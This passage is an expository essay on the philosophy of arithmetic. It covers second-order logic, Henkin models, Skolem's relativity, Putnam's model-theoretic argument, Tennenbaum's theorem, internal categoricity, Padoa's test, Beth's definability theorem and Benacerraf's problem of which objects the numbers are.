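| With "there are uncountably many" | No | Yes, for countable lists of axioms | No |
| With "there are only finitely many" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Infinitary, with countable "and" and "or" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full second-order | Yes | No | No |

Second-order logic therefore gives up more than is necessary to single out the natural numbers alone. But a logic with the downward Löwenheim–Skolem property cannot single out the real numbers, because there are uncountably many of them, so a writer who needs both structures has a reason to accept this loss.

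Logics that fix the natural numbers are not compact, so they also can't have a complete system of finite proofs. If every consequence of every list of axioms had a finite proof, the logic would be compact, by the same argument as for first-order logic. Infinitary logic does have a completeness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, but its proofs can be infinitely long.

### Consequences that no program can list

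The second-order axioms are categorical, so for every sentence of arithmetic, either the sentence or its negation is a consequence of them. No program can determine which for every sentence.

No program can list all the consequences of the second-order axioms. If one could, we could find out whether any sentence of arithmetic is true by running the program until either the sentence or its negation appeared, as one of them eventually would. This would also let us determine whether any given program halts on a given input, because Gödel's method of coding with numbers turns "this program halts on this input" into a sentence of arithmetic. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly answer every question of this kind.

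The same argument shows that second-order logic as a whole has no complete proof procedure. The three axioms and the definitions of addition and multiplication fit into a single sentence A. A sentence φ is true of the natural numbers exactly when "if A, then φ" is true in every interpretation. A program that listed every second-order sentence true in every interpretation would therefore also list the truths of arithmetic. Jaakko Hintikka and Richard Montague proved the stronger result that no second-order formula about the natural numbers can define which second-order sentences are true in every interpretation.

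Incompleteness takes a different form in second-order logic. In first-order logic, if PA doesn't prove a sentence, there is a model of PA in which the sentence is false. In second-order logic, a sentence can be true in the only model of the axioms and still have no proof from them. For example, take any proof rules that a computer can check and that never lead from truth to falsehood. The statement that these rules never derive a contradiction from the second-order axioms is a consequence of those axioms, but by Gödel's theorem the rules do not prove it. If we add this statement as an axiom, the rules still do not prove the corresponding statement about the larger system.

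*Monadic* second-order logic has variables for properties of single objects but not for relations between objects. This is enough to state the induction axiom, so the three axioms still have only one model. J. Richard Büchi proved in 1962 that a program can also answer every question about the natural numbers that this logic can express using 0 and S. The method turns each question into one about an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads an endless tape. But this logic cannot define addition. Adding variables for relations makes it possible to define both addition and multiplication, and then no program can answer every question.

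### Whether second-order logic is logic

The economist Steven Landsburg thought the missing proof procedure was fatal to Yudkowsky's account of numbers, which equated the study of numbers with the study of what follows from the second-order axioms. In *Accounting for Numbers*, Landsburg (2012) replied that "second order logic is not logic". He sees the point of logic as deriving conclusions mechanically from the form of sentences, without regard to their meaning. From "all bachelors are unmarried" and "Walter is a bachelor" we can infer that Walter is unmarried without knowing who Walter is or what a bachelor is. To find all the consequences of second-order axioms, we would have to think about what the sentences mean. But Yudkowsky wanted to explain the meaning of statements about numbers by what follows from the axioms, so on Landsburg's view he has the order of explanation backwards.

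Landsburg compares second-order logic with a system that takes every truth of arithmetic as an axiom. Such a system isn't legitimate because no mechanical test can determine whether a statement is an axiom. He argues that in second-order logic we can identify the axioms mechanically but not the rules of inference. He adds that a computer can check a first-order proof but not a second-order one.

This last claim is wrong if the proof uses a fixed set of rules. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann published such rules in 1938. They extend the first-order rules to properties and relations and add a *comprehension schema*, which provides, for each formula, a relation that holds of exactly the objects the formula describes. For example, the rules permit the step from "2 + 5 is less than 9" to "there is a relation in which 2 + 5 stands to 9". A computer can check each such step as easily as a first-order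 one, and *proof assistants*, programs that check formal proofs, do so routinely. Two of them, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL, use higher-order logic, which also has variables for properties of properties. In 2014 a team led by Thomas Hales used HOL Light and Isabelle to finish checking his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal balls.

When a reader raised this point in the comments, Landsburg conceded that a computer can check a proof only if someone has specified the rules it uses. Another reader brought up the standard result that no proof system for second-order logic can be all three of sound (it never leads from truth to falsehood), complete (it proves everything that follows) and effective (a program can check its proofs). The reader suggested that effectiveness might not be the property to give up. Landsburg answered that an unsound system would be useless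 as a foundation for arithmetic, and that completeness is the whole point if arithmetical truth is supposed to consist in what follows from the axioms.

The objection survives the correction, but in a narrower form. Second-order proofs are as mechanical as any others, but no mechanical system captures second-order *consequence*. Whether this disqualifies second-order logic depends on what we want a logic to do. Second-order consequence meets Tarski's definition, truth in every model of the axioms, just as first-order consequence does. Gödel had to prove that first-order consequence agrees with provability, and even in first-order logic a program can list what follows from a set of axioms but cannot, in general, determine that a sentence does not follow.

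It seems better to treat the dispute as one about what Yudkowsky may claim. He can claim that the axioms settle every arithmetical question, because this requires only that they be categorical. But derivation from the axioms can't be how every question gets its answer, since any fixed system leaves some questions underivable. Landsburg is also right that the uniqueness depends on a prior understanding of "all properties", a notion that may itself be unclear.

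### Why Yudkowsky wants the stronger logic

Yudkowsky discusses the lack of a complete proof procedure in a later dialogue, *Second-Order Logic*. One speaker gives several reasons for needing the stronger logic, and the other presents the case of mathematicians who distrust it.

One argument for stronger logics is that people need to be able to talk about finiteness. First-order set theory has a definition of "finite", but different collections satisfy it in different models. A collection can count as finite only because the model lacks the one-to-one pairing that would show the collection to be infinite. The defender of stronger logics objects that such a collection would not have a billion members, or any other finite number, and that someone restricted to first-order logic cannot express what is wrong.

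Time provides another reason. When the sceptical speaker asks what it means to believe axioms whose consequences you can't derive, the defender describes a machine that searches for a proof of a contradiction in PA. If PA is consistent, the machine never halts, although it does halt in some nonstandard models of PA. The defender expects never to see it halt, and thinks this is because time is connected. This means that anyone who starts now and moves from each moment to the next will reach every later moment. Second-order logic can express connectedness. If we draw moments as dots, with a line from each to the next, the dots are connected if every nonempty collection that includes all its members' neighbours includes every dot.

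The sceptical speaker points out that first-order set theory also proves that PA is consistent, so it makes the same prediction about this machine. The defender asks why anyone should expect physical time to exclude exactly the nonstandard moments that set theory excludes. A similar machine could search for a contradiction in set theory, and predicting its behaviour would require a still stronger theory. The simpler explanation is that people assume only ordinary moments exist, then choose their theories to match.

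This is a good account of why people trust these theories, but the experiment adds less than it seems to. PA already proves, for each ordinary step, that the machine is still running at that step, so no observation at a particular time can separate the two logics. They differ only over the general statement that the machine never halts.

The defender also makes an argument about evidence. First-order induction is an infinite list of axioms, and someone who thought only in first-order logic would see no connection between them. Each would need its own evidence, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all true. The second-order axiom makes them all cases of one short rule. Yudkowsky has artificial intelligence in mind. A system that learns from experience could adopt the second-order axiom as a single hypothesis instead of having to accept infinitely many. The sceptical speaker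 answers that one could design a learner to give some probability to an infinite list of axioms, as long as a program can generate the list.

One axiom is easier to learn than infinitely many, but a system that reasons by proof cannot use it alone. To apply the axiom to "x is even", the system must first establish that some property belongs to exactly the even numbers. Hilbert and Ackermann's system gets this from the comprehension schema, which also has a separate case for every formula. The infinite list has therefore moved from the axioms of arithmetic to the rules of the logic. This is still an improvement, because the same schema serves every subject the system reasons about.

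## Whether the stronger logic has a fixed meaning of its own

Dedekind's proof applies induction to particular properties, such as "is the partner of something in the other model", so it works only if "all properties" in the induction axiom includes them. In 1950 the American logician Leon Henkin described a way of reading second-order sentences that may leave them out. A *Henkin model* consists of some objects and a stock of properties and relations, and "all properties" means all the properties in the stock. The stock must satisfy the comprehension schema, so it contains a property for every collection of objects that a second-order formula describes. On the *full* interpretation, which the previous section assumed, the stock contains a property for every collection of objects, whether or not any formula describes it.

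A model with one extra chain shows how the crucial property can be missing. The model consists of the ordinary numbers 0 → 1 → 2 → … and a separate chain … → A → B → C → …. Its stock contains only the properties that belong to finitely many objects or to all but finitely many. Suppose a property in the stock belongs to 0, and to the successor of every object it belongs to. It then belongs to all the ordinary numbers, of which there are infinitely many, so only finitely many objects can lack it. If any object on the extra chain lacked it, the infinitely many objects before that one would have to lack it too, so every object on the chain has it. The induction axiom is therefore true in this model. The property of being an ordinary number would make the axiom false, but it is not in the stock, because infinitely many objects have it and infinitely many lack it.

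This small stock does not satisfy all of Henkin's requirements. It has a property for every formula in 0 and S that does not generalise about properties, but it lacks one for some formulas that do, including some that describe exactly the ordinary numbers. A stock that meets the whole comprehension schema also contains a relation of addition, so the extra objects must form infinitely many blocks, as in nonstandard models of PA.

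Such models exist because Henkin proved a completeness theorem for his interpretation, which says that whatever is true in every Henkin model of some axioms has a proof from them. Proofs are finite, so compactness holds again. Väänänen (2026), in *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux*, gives the natural example of the second-order axioms for the numbers with "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on added. Every finite part of this collection has a model, so the whole has a Henkin model, although it has no full model.

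The rules of proof are the same on both interpretations, so nobody can tell from a person's proofs which one they have in mind. The sceptical speaker in *Second-Order Logic* makes this point by treating properties as a second sort of object in a first-order theory. Everything provable in second-order logic is provable in that theory too, and the extra power of second-order logic comes from taking it on faith that "all properties" really means all of them. Väänänen agrees that Henkin models correspond exactly to models of such a theory, but he warns against concluding that second-order logic is merely first-order logic, because the comprehension schema is a substantial assumption about which collections exist.

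### Skolem's relativity

Specifying that one means the full interpretation relies on set theory, because an interpretation is full when its stock of collections leaves none out, and set theory is the theory of collections. Väänänen writes that without set theory to guarantee fullness, nothing would rule out the nonstandard Henkin models. But the usual axioms of set theory are first-order, and they have unintended models too.

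Skolem drew attention to this in a 1922 address to Scandinavian mathematicians. If the axioms of set theory have a model, then by the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem they have a countable one. Yet the axioms prove that some collections, such as the collection of all sets of natural numbers, are uncountable. These facts are consistent because "uncountable" is true of a collection in a model when the model contains no pairing of its members with the natural numbers. Someone outside the countable model can construct such a pairing, but it is not one of the model's objects. Skolem concluded that notions like "uncountable" are relative. According to Janè's *Reflections on Skolem's Relativity of Set-Theoretical Concepts* (2001), Skolem held this view of set-theoretical concepts from 1922 onwards, and of all mathematical notions by 1958.

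That last step goes too far for small numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox* points out that first-order models capture "x has two members" and "x has seventeen members" quite precisely. Moore (1985), in *Set Theory, Skolem's Paradox and the Tractatus*, objects to the claim that the collection of all sets of numbers is uncountable for us but countable from another point of view. He argues that the claim must belong to some framework to be intelligible, and that it is wrong because the collection is simply uncountable within that framework.

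Moore's objection makes the relativity hard to state, but it does not restore the uniqueness proof. By compactness, if set theory is consistent, it has models whose "natural numbers" include nonstandard ones. Dedekind's theorem is true in these models too, because set theory proves it. In each of them, every system that counts as a full model of the second-order axioms is isomorphic to the same nonstandard series. Proving the theorem therefore doesn't rule out that we are working in such a model. Yudkowsky's sceptic replies, "But everybody says that," when the defender of second-order logic insists on living in the set theory that really has all the subsets.

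### Putnam's argument and Landsburg's

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, extended the problem from sets to language as a whole. He argued against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is so independent of our theories that even a theory passing every test might be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives the argument. Suppose we had an ideal theory, formalised in first-order logic, that was consistent and passed every test we could conceive of. Suppose also that the world is infinite and the theory implies this. The theory has a model by the completeness theorem, and it has one with exactly as many objects as the world by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems. We can pair the model's objects one-to-one with the things in the world, and let each word apply to the partners of whatever it applied to in the model.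 The theory is true of the world on this interpretation, whatever its words originally meant.

A realist will reply that the interpretation is perverse, because something other than the theory fixes what words refer to, such as the causal connection between cats and the word "cat". Putnam answers that this is "just more theory". Stating the causal account adds sentences to the theory, and a sceptic can reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the others. *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that causality "now becomes just another" relation.

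The "just more theory" answer applies directly to second-order logic. A writer might add, "By 'all properties' I mean every property whatsoever, including those that nobody can describe." If the enlarged theory is consistent, it has a Henkin model, in which "every property whatsoever" refers only to the properties in that model's stock. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam himself thought such indeterminacy of reference was an absurd consequence of metaphysical realism, and therefore refuted it. Much of the later debate, it adds, concerns whether the "just more theory" answer is legitimate.

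Landsburg's complaint in *Accounting for Numbers* is less sweeping. Even if second-order logic counts as logic, he writes, the theorem that its number axioms have a unique model requires "a substantial dose of set theory". Yudkowsky has therefore explained numbers only by assuming sets. Landsburg sees no gain in this, because people studied numbers formally for millennia before they did the same for sets. He also thinks Yudkowsky's imaginary logician is impossible, because anyone who understands logic understands proofs, a proof is a sequence of steps, and anyone who understands sequences already knows a lot about numbers. Some of Landsburg's readers replied that a person can reason in sequence without the concept of a sequence. This is true, but the logician in the dialogue also thinks about what follows from a set of axioms, which is harder to do without the concept.

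Meadows (2025), in *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse*, states the circularity objection as a point about evidence. Someone who doubts that there is a single intended number series should doubt even more that there is a single collection of *all* sets of numbers, and the full interpretation presupposes that collection. Meadows adds that the numbers may still be unique; the objection is only that Dedekind's theorem gives no compelling evidence that they are.

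A logic that assumes less about sets is less exposed to this charge. Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026), in *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics*, use a version of the omega-rule strong enough to exclude extra chains. With this rule, PA has only one model, and so does Robinson's Q, a much weaker theory with no induction schema. They argue that their approach requires only the notions of finite and countably infinite, not the notion of an ordered number series, so it does not assume what it is meant to secure. But the rule has one premise for each of the names 0, S0, SS0 and so on, and anyone using it has to understand that the list includes nothing else. Someone who doubts that "and so on" has a fixed meaning will have the same doubt about this rule.

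### Machines that never halt

Yudkowsky's defender of second-order logic eventually stops relying on set theory and appeals to physics, using the machine that searches for a contradiction in PA. If the machine never halts because time contains only standard moments, then the world contains a series ordered like the standard natural numbers, and we can use "number" to mean whatever counts those moments.

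The previous section noted that no observation at a particular moment could confirm this. The meaning of "never" is also a problem. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, points out that in a nonstandard model the same kind of machine does halt, after a nonstandard number of minutes. The physicist Sean Carroll had suggested that the machine's behaviour is a question about physical reality. Clarke-Doane asks us to suppose that nobody ever runs the machine. The question is then what *would* happen if somebody did, and nothing in the actual world settles that.

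The universe may also be finite, in which case its moments do not form an endless series. Yudkowsky's defender would not want to build an AI that assumed the universe was finite, in case that was wrong. He proposes that an AI should act as if only the smallest possible numbers ever appear in physics, by the standard of a true mathematical universe that the AI cannot fully describe. He says he is still working out how to formalise this. The sceptic suspects that any formal version would look the same as believing that one lives inside a model of first-order set theory.

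The appeal to time relies on a fact about the world, whereas Putnam expected another sentence. But it helps only if time is endless and has no nonstandard moments, and the only reason to believe there are no nonstandard moments is that we already understand how they differ from standard ones.

### Tennenbaum's theorem

Another way to exclude nonstandard models uses what people can do with numbers. In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved that in a countable nonstandard model of PA, neither addition nor multiplication is computable. Since the model is countable, we can label its objects with ordinary numbers. Addition is computable if some program, given the labels of any two objects, returns the label of their sum. For addition, the proof goes like this:

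1. Number all the computer programs. Let A contain the number of every program that outputs 0 when given its own number, and let B contain the number of every program that outputs 1. No program can separate A from B by always answering, with "yes" for everything in A and "no" for everything in B. If one could, we could make it output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" and then give it its own number. If it output 1, its number would be in B, so it should have answered "no" and output 0. If it output 0, its number would be in A, so it should have output 1.
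2. For each ordinary number n, run the first n programs on their own numbers for n steps each. Some number d is divisible by the kth prime whenever program k has output 0 by then, and not divisible by it whenever program k has output 1. A formula of arithmetic expresses that n has such a d, and this formula is true of every ordinary n. No formula is true of the ordinary numbers alone, so some nonstandard n has such a d too.
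3. This d separates A from B. Every program in A or B produces its output after an ordinary number of steps, which is fewer than n. So d is divisible by the primes for A and not by the primes for B.
4. Suppose that addition were computable. To find out whether a prime p divides d, a program could search for an object q and a remainder r smaller than p, such that p copies of q, plus r, add up to d. PA guarantees that q and r exist, so the search would always end. The program would then separate A from B, which is impossible.

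People learn what numbers are partly by learning to add. If addition in the intended model must be a procedure that can be carried out, Tennenbaum's theorem excludes every countable nonstandard model. Uncountable models are also excluded, because programs work on finite strings of symbols and there are only countably many of these. This argument does not use second-order logic.

Critics answer that "computable" presupposes the standard numbers, because a computation must halt after finitely many steps. The sentence "some program computes addition" is true even in nonstandard models, where a computation may count as halting after a nonstandard number of steps. Adding this sentence to PA therefore excludes no models. A defender can say that the ability to add, rather than a sentence about it, excludes the nonstandard models. But people and machines only ever add numbers near the start of the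 series, where all the models agree.

### Proving a match inside one language

Internal categoricity avoids talk of models. We can write a single second-order sentence stating that if 0 and S satisfy the number axioms on one collection, and 0′ and S′ satisfy them on another, then some relation matches the two systems exactly. This sentence has an ordinary finite proof, which follows Dedekind's reasoning. Väänänen regards this result as more convincing than the usual theorem, because whether a string of symbols is a proof does not depend on what "all properties" means.

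The sentence has a proof, so it is true in every Henkin model. Two number systems within the same Henkin model must therefore match, even if both are nonstandard. If only one of them had extra chains, the matching would single out the ordinary numbers in that system. The stock would then contain the property of being one of those numbers, and the system with extra chains would violate induction. But number systems in *different* Henkin models can fail to match, because neither model's stock contains the relation that would connect them.

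There is a first-order version too. Väänänen notes in his 2020 paper that it may seem false, given how many models PA has. This version uses two sets of arithmetical symbols at once and lets the induction schema for each include formulas containing the other's symbols. Suppose we give the ordinary numbers their usual addition and multiplication, and also a second pair of operations that makes them into a nonstandard model. Each system satisfies PA in its own vocabulary. But if the second pair of operations is definable in arithmetic, a formula in the combined vocabulary picks out the second system's ordinary numbers, and the second system's induction fails for that formula.

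The philosopher Charles Parsons used this idea to explain how two people can know that they mean the same thing by "number". He imagined two speakers, Kurt and Michael, who are each committed to applying induction to any vocabulary they come to understand. Once they understand each other's number words, each can prove that the other's numbers match his own. If they then disagree about an arithmetical sentence, one of them has made a mistake. Button and Walsh, in *Structure and Categoricity* (2015), consider extending the argument to set theory, where it would show that speakers share a subject "so far as it goes".

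This is a strong result for Kurt and Michael, and it may be all that communication requires. But it does not show that the numbers they share are the standard ones. A sceptic can interpret everything both of them say in a single Henkin model with extra chains, and their proof will still be valid.

In *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, Cheng (2026) argues that internal categoricity also cannot refute someone who thinks that rival theories of arithmetic are equally legitimate. The proof requires both speakers to accept a combined language and to extend induction to all of it. If the two systems have separate domains, it also requires a third, background arithmetic to describe the matching. Lavinia Picollo and Daniel Waxman, who argued in 2025 that conflicting arithmetical theories can each be true in their own languages, can refuse to combine the languages. A match also doesn't settle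 which theory to accept. If Kurt and Michael both wonder whether to add "PA is consistent" or its negation to PA, they can infer from the match between their numbers that they should make the same choice, but not which one.

Meadows also found that internal categoricity can depend on how the axioms are written. His main example is MV, a theory by John Steel that describes many universes of sets. Some of these universes satisfy the *continuum hypothesis*, the claim that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers, and others do not. Meadows proves that MV is internally categorical with one list of axioms but not with another, although both lists have the same consequences. He says that the same is true of PA and of standard set theory. A schema gains new instances when the vocabulary grows, but a fixed list of sentences does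 not, so two lists with the same consequences in the original vocabulary can have different consequences in a larger one. MV was designed to leave the continuum hypothesis open, yet it can be internally categorical, so internal categoricity evidently does not guarantee that every question has an answer.

### Facts that fix meaning

David Lewis rejected the "just more theory" answer. He argued that, under the proposal that causation fixes reference, an interpretation is correct only if the words really do stand in the right causal relations to things. An interpretation that makes the sentence "causation fixes reference" true by changing the meaning of "causation" fails this condition. In Lewis's own view, reference also depends partly on how natural the candidate meanings are.

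This seems to be a good answer to Putnam, because a condition on interpretations is different from a sentence that describes it, just as being married is different from saying "I am married". But the answer only allows that some fact could fix the meaning of "all properties", without identifying that fact. Causation is an unlikely candidate, since collections of numbers do not cause anything. The way people use words looks more promising. Kurt and Michael are disposed to apply induction to any new word, and this disposition is a fact about them whether or not they ever state it. But they will only ever learn finitely many words, and a Henkin model can contain a property for each of those words.

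Baldwin and Brîncuş try to dissolve the problem. They respond to Button and Walsh, who ask how anyone who understands mathematical structure in terms of isomorphism can pick out one particular structure. People who deny having a special faculty of mathematical intuition seem to have to describe the structure with a theory, which leads back to the uniqueness proof. Baldwin and Brîncuş reply that a mathematician can construct the number series within set theory and then consider everything isomorphic to it. If someone asks how set theory itself refers to anything, they answer, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that a question posed outside every framework has no content. This describes mathematical practice well, but it will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether two people working in the same framework could still mean different things.

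### Where philosophers still divide

The participants in this debate accept the theorems but disagree about whether our grasp of the numbers needs a theorem to guarantee it, and whether it is any better than our grasp of sets. Landsburg thinks that numbers are "out there" and that we perceive them directly. In a 2009 passage that Cheng quotes, the philosopher Peter Koellner wrote that our conception of the natural numbers is too clear for pluralism about arithmetic to be tenable. He left open whether pluralism might hold for the continuum hypothesis.

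Clarke-Doane also separates arithmetic from the rest of mathematics, but for a different reason. He thinks most of mathematics resembles geometry, where many incompatible systems are equally good. If the same were true of arithmetic, there would be no fact about whether a theory is consistent, since consistency is an arithmetical matter. An inconsistent theory implies every prediction, so there would also be no fact about whether an experiment confirms a physical theory, or even about what counts as a formula. This last point is a problem for the sceptic, because Henkin's and Skolem's results are about formulas and proofs of finite length. A sceptic who uses them to show that "finite" has no fixed meaning has to use the word in the argument. This defence doesn't work for "all properties", because the sceptic can make the argument without that notion.

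Cheng thinks the case for a single arithmetic is stronger for some sentences than for others. He defends adding "PA is consistent" to PA. But the logician Harvey Friedman has found concrete arithmetical sentences that can be proved only with *large cardinal* axioms, which assert that extremely large infinite sets exist. Cheng argues that choosing between such a sentence and its negation depends on whether we can justify those axioms, and that this dependence casts doubt on how clear our conception of the numbers is. A realist can answer that a sentence may be true of the numbers even if nobody has good reason to accept any axioms that would prove it.

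## Fixing a single term and tying it to the thing meant

Doubts about "all properties" call a whole language into question. Most people who write a specification have an easier task, because they are adding one word to a vocabulary that everyone already understands. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) gives the example of a detective who announces that Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other. The detective is partly guessing that one person did all these things, and partly deciding to call that person "Jack the Ripper". If there was such a person, the new name refers to him, and listeners only have to understand the old words in the description.

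If nobody fits the description perfectly, the name can refer to whoever comes closest. If two people come equally close, it refers equally to both, which Lewis regards as a mild and familiar kind of indeterminacy. The detective can also introduce two names together by saying what Jack did, what Jill did and how the two were related. Someone who introduces a word by axioms can test beforehand whether the axioms leave room for a rival candidate.

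### Padoa's test

The Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described the test in 1900. You can show that a set of axioms does not fix a new term by finding two models of the axioms that have the same objects and agree on all the old terms, but disagree on the new one. The two addition tables for a five-hour clock in the first section are an example, because they agree on 0 and minus but not on plus.

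In the integers, with addition as the old term and "greater than" as the new one, no collection of truths about addition and order can fix the meaning of "greater than". In one model, "greater than" has its usual meaning. A second model has the same integers and the same addition, but "greater than" means what "less than" usually does. Replacing every number with its negative turns one model into the other, because this preserves addition (2 + 3 = 5 becomes −2 + −3 = −5) and reverses the order. The two models are therefore isomorphic, so the same sentences using only addition and "greater than" are true in both, including "if x is greater than y, then x + z is greater than y + z".

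Adding a name for 1 and the axiom "1 is greater than 0" rules out the mirror image but does not fix "greater than". The test applies to every model of the axioms, including nonstandard ones. In one model of all the first-order truths about addition, 1 and order, each element is a pair made up of a fraction and an integer. To add two pairs, we add their fractions and add their integers. The pair with the larger fraction is greater, and if the fractions are equal, the pair with the larger integer is greater. The number 1 is the pair (0, 1). Changing the sign of every fraction preserves addition and leaves 1 unchanged, but it makes (½, 0) less than (0, 0) instead of greater. So two models can have the same addition and the same 1 but different orders.

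Adding multiplication does fix the order. In 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved that every non-negative integer is the sum of four squares; for example, 7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. No negative integer is a sum of squares. We can therefore define "x is greater than y" as follows:

- x = y + a² + b² + c² + d², for some a, b, c and d that are not all 0.

This equivalence is a first-order truth about the integers, so it holds in the nonstandard models too. Any two models that agree on addition and multiplication must agree on the order.

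A single square is enough to define "less than" for the real numbers. *Three classical theorems*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Colorado, introduces the relation through the usual axioms for an ordered field, then gives an equivalent definition in which a is less than b when adding some non-zero square to a gives b. But the same axioms do not fix the order in every number system. In the system of numbers of the form p + q√2, where p and q are fractions, replacing √2 with −√2 throughout preserves addition and multiplication, so the axioms allow √2 to be either greater or less than 0. In the real numbers, √2 must be greater than 0 because it is the square of a real number, though it is not the square of any number of the form p + q√2.

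### Beth's theorem

Each of these examples ended with either two models that differ on the term or a definition of it. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that in first-order logic one or the other always exists. Van Benthem (2026) explains in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* that Beth reached the result by thinking about Padoa's method and its use in the foundations of geometry. According to nLab's *Beth definability theorem*, Tarski had already dealt with a logic of types in 1935.

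An *explicit definition* of a new word P is a formula D(x) that uses only the old terms, where the axioms imply that x is P exactly when D(x) is true. Beth's theorem is that P has an explicit definition in some first-order axioms if any two models of those axioms that have the same objects and interpret the old terms the same way also agree on P. The converse holds because models with the same objects that agree on every term in a definition also agree on what it defines.

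The standard proof uses a later theorem by the American logician William Craig. If one first-order sentence implies another, Craig's theorem provides a sentence between them, which the first implies and which implies the second, and which contains only vocabulary that both share. The proof then goes like this:

1. Make a copy of the axioms with a new word P′ in place of P. Since the axioms fix P, the axioms and their copy together imply that whatever is P is also P′.
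2. By compactness, finitely many axioms are enough for this. Join them into one sentence A, and let A′ be its copy. Let c name an arbitrary object. Then "A, and c is P" implies "if A′, then c is P′".
3. These two sentences share only the old terms and the name c. By Craig's theorem, there is a sentence D(c) between them that uses nothing else.
4. Since "A, and c is P" implies D(c), the axioms imply that if c is P, then D(c). Since D(c) implies "if A′, then c is P′", we can change P′ back to P and conclude that the axioms also imply that if D(c), then c is P. So D is a definition of P.

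Suppose someone writing a specification has fifty first-order axioms about a new word and believes the word can't be defined in the vocabulary they have chosen. If they are right, two models of the axioms agree on every old term but disagree on the new one. Adding fifty more axioms in the same vocabulary won't help unless they make a definition possible. The writer can look for either the definition or the pair of models, and failing to find one is some reason to look for the other.

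The theorem does not guarantee a usable definition. Van Benthem points out that the definition may be too unwieldy for people to grasp. In second-order logic, we can easily define P by saying that x is P when some property satisfies all the axioms for P and x has that property. This definition is correct if the axioms fix P, but it only repeats the axioms.

The theorem also fails if only finite models count, as the wiki article *Beth definability* notes. For example, we can introduce the word "even" for objects in a line, with the axioms that the first object is not even and that exactly one of any two neighbours is even. In a finite line, these axioms settle which objects are even. But no first-order formula about "comes before" picks out the even places in finite lines of every length, because a formula of a given length can't distinguish two long enough lines when one has a single extra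 object. This is consistent with Beth's theorem because the axioms don't settle which objects are even in some infinite models. A series with a first object but no last can be followed by a series with a last object but no first, and then the axioms don't determine whether the last object is even. A writer who cares only about finite cases can therefore fix the meaning of a word that has no first-order definition.

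It is also not enough for the old terms to settle the new word within each model. Suppose a manual for a control panel states only that either the green lamps are the safe ones or the non-green lamps are. On any panel, lamps of the same colour are either all safe or all unsafe, so every automorphism that preserves colour also preserves safety. But two panels with the same arrangement of colours can differ in which lamps are safe. Van Benthem explains that, in general, this weaker condition guarantees only a list of definitions, one of which is correct in each model, but not necessarily the same one in all of them. The manual gives two such definitions without specifying which one applies.

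The distinction matters to philosophers who hold that mental facts *supervene* on physical facts, meaning that situations cannot differ mentally unless they also differ physically. Many like this view because it ties the mental to the physical without claiming that mental words have physical definitions. But if they stated it as a first-order theory about all possible situations, Beth's theorem would supply the definitions they wanted to avoid. They could reply that the subject doesn't fit into a first-order theory, or accept the definitions but argue, as van Benthem suggests, that a definition nobody can grasp is not much of a reduction.

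### Different objects in the same places

Mathematicians introduce i into the complex numbers as a number whose square is −1, but −i has the same square. If we exchange a + bi and a − bi throughout, addition and multiplication are unchanged. For example, (1 + 2i)(3 + i) = 1 + 7i becomes (1 − 2i)(3 − i) = 1 − 7i, which is also true. So two models can have the same numbers, addition and multiplication but differ in which number is i. By Padoa's test, the axioms do not fix i, and no definition in terms of addition and multiplication can. Drawing i above the line of real numbers doesn't fix it either, because a diagram with i below the line fits the same equations.

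People can get correct answers without finding out which number i really is, provided that everyone who shares results uses the same sign convention. Physicists and electrical engineers often put opposite signs in front of i when they describe a wave, so they have to convert when they combine their formulas.

The natural numbers have no such symmetry, but there is still a question about which objects they are. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf, in *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965), imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, whose parents teach them set theory before arithmetic. Each boy then learns which of the sets he already knows are the numbers. Writing ∅ for the set with no members, and starting at 1 as Benacerraf does, they learn this:

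| | Ernie | Johnny |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |
| Rule for the next number | The last number together with all its members | The set whose only member is the last number |
| Is 3 a member of 17? | Yes | No |
| How many members does 17 have? | 17 | 1 |

Both boys can prove Peano's axioms, do sums and count marbles, but they disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. When they ask people who learned numbers in the ordinary way, those people have no answer. Benacerraf argues that if 3 were a particular set, there would have to be some reason to think it was that set and no other. He finds no such reason in the way people use number words, and concludes that 3 is not a set. He adds that set theory can be reconstructed within a theory of *ordinal numbers*, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. If reconstructing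 one theory in another showed what the first theory's objects really were, sets would also turn out to be numbers.

He goes further and concludes that numbers are not objects at all. In his view, being 3 is just coming after 2 and 1 and before 4, 5 and the rest. This conclusion depends on his assumption that there can be a fact about which object 3 is only if someone could have a reason to believe it. A person who thinks numbers exist independently of us can reject that assumption. But a writer of specifications can still accept the more modest point that if no use of a word depends on whether 3 is a member of 17, the specification doesn't need to settle it.

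Benacerraf thinks the right structure is not quite sufficient, and he also requires that the order be computable. Suppose we give every formula of first-order logic a code number. One list contains the code numbers of the formulas that are true in every interpretation, and another contains the rest. Taking a number from each list in turn produces a series with the same order as 1, 2, 3 and so on. But no program can always determine which of two numbers comes first in this series, so nobody could use it to count. The American philosopher W. V. Quine had denied that any condition beyond structure was necessary.

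Stewart Shapiro, another philosopher of mathematics, tries to preserve the idea that number words refer to definite objects. He takes "27" to refer to a place in an abstract structure that exists whether or not anything occupies its places. *Structure and Categoricity* questions why the word would refer to that place when any other object could play the role of 27 after a suitable relabelling.

### Relabelling everything

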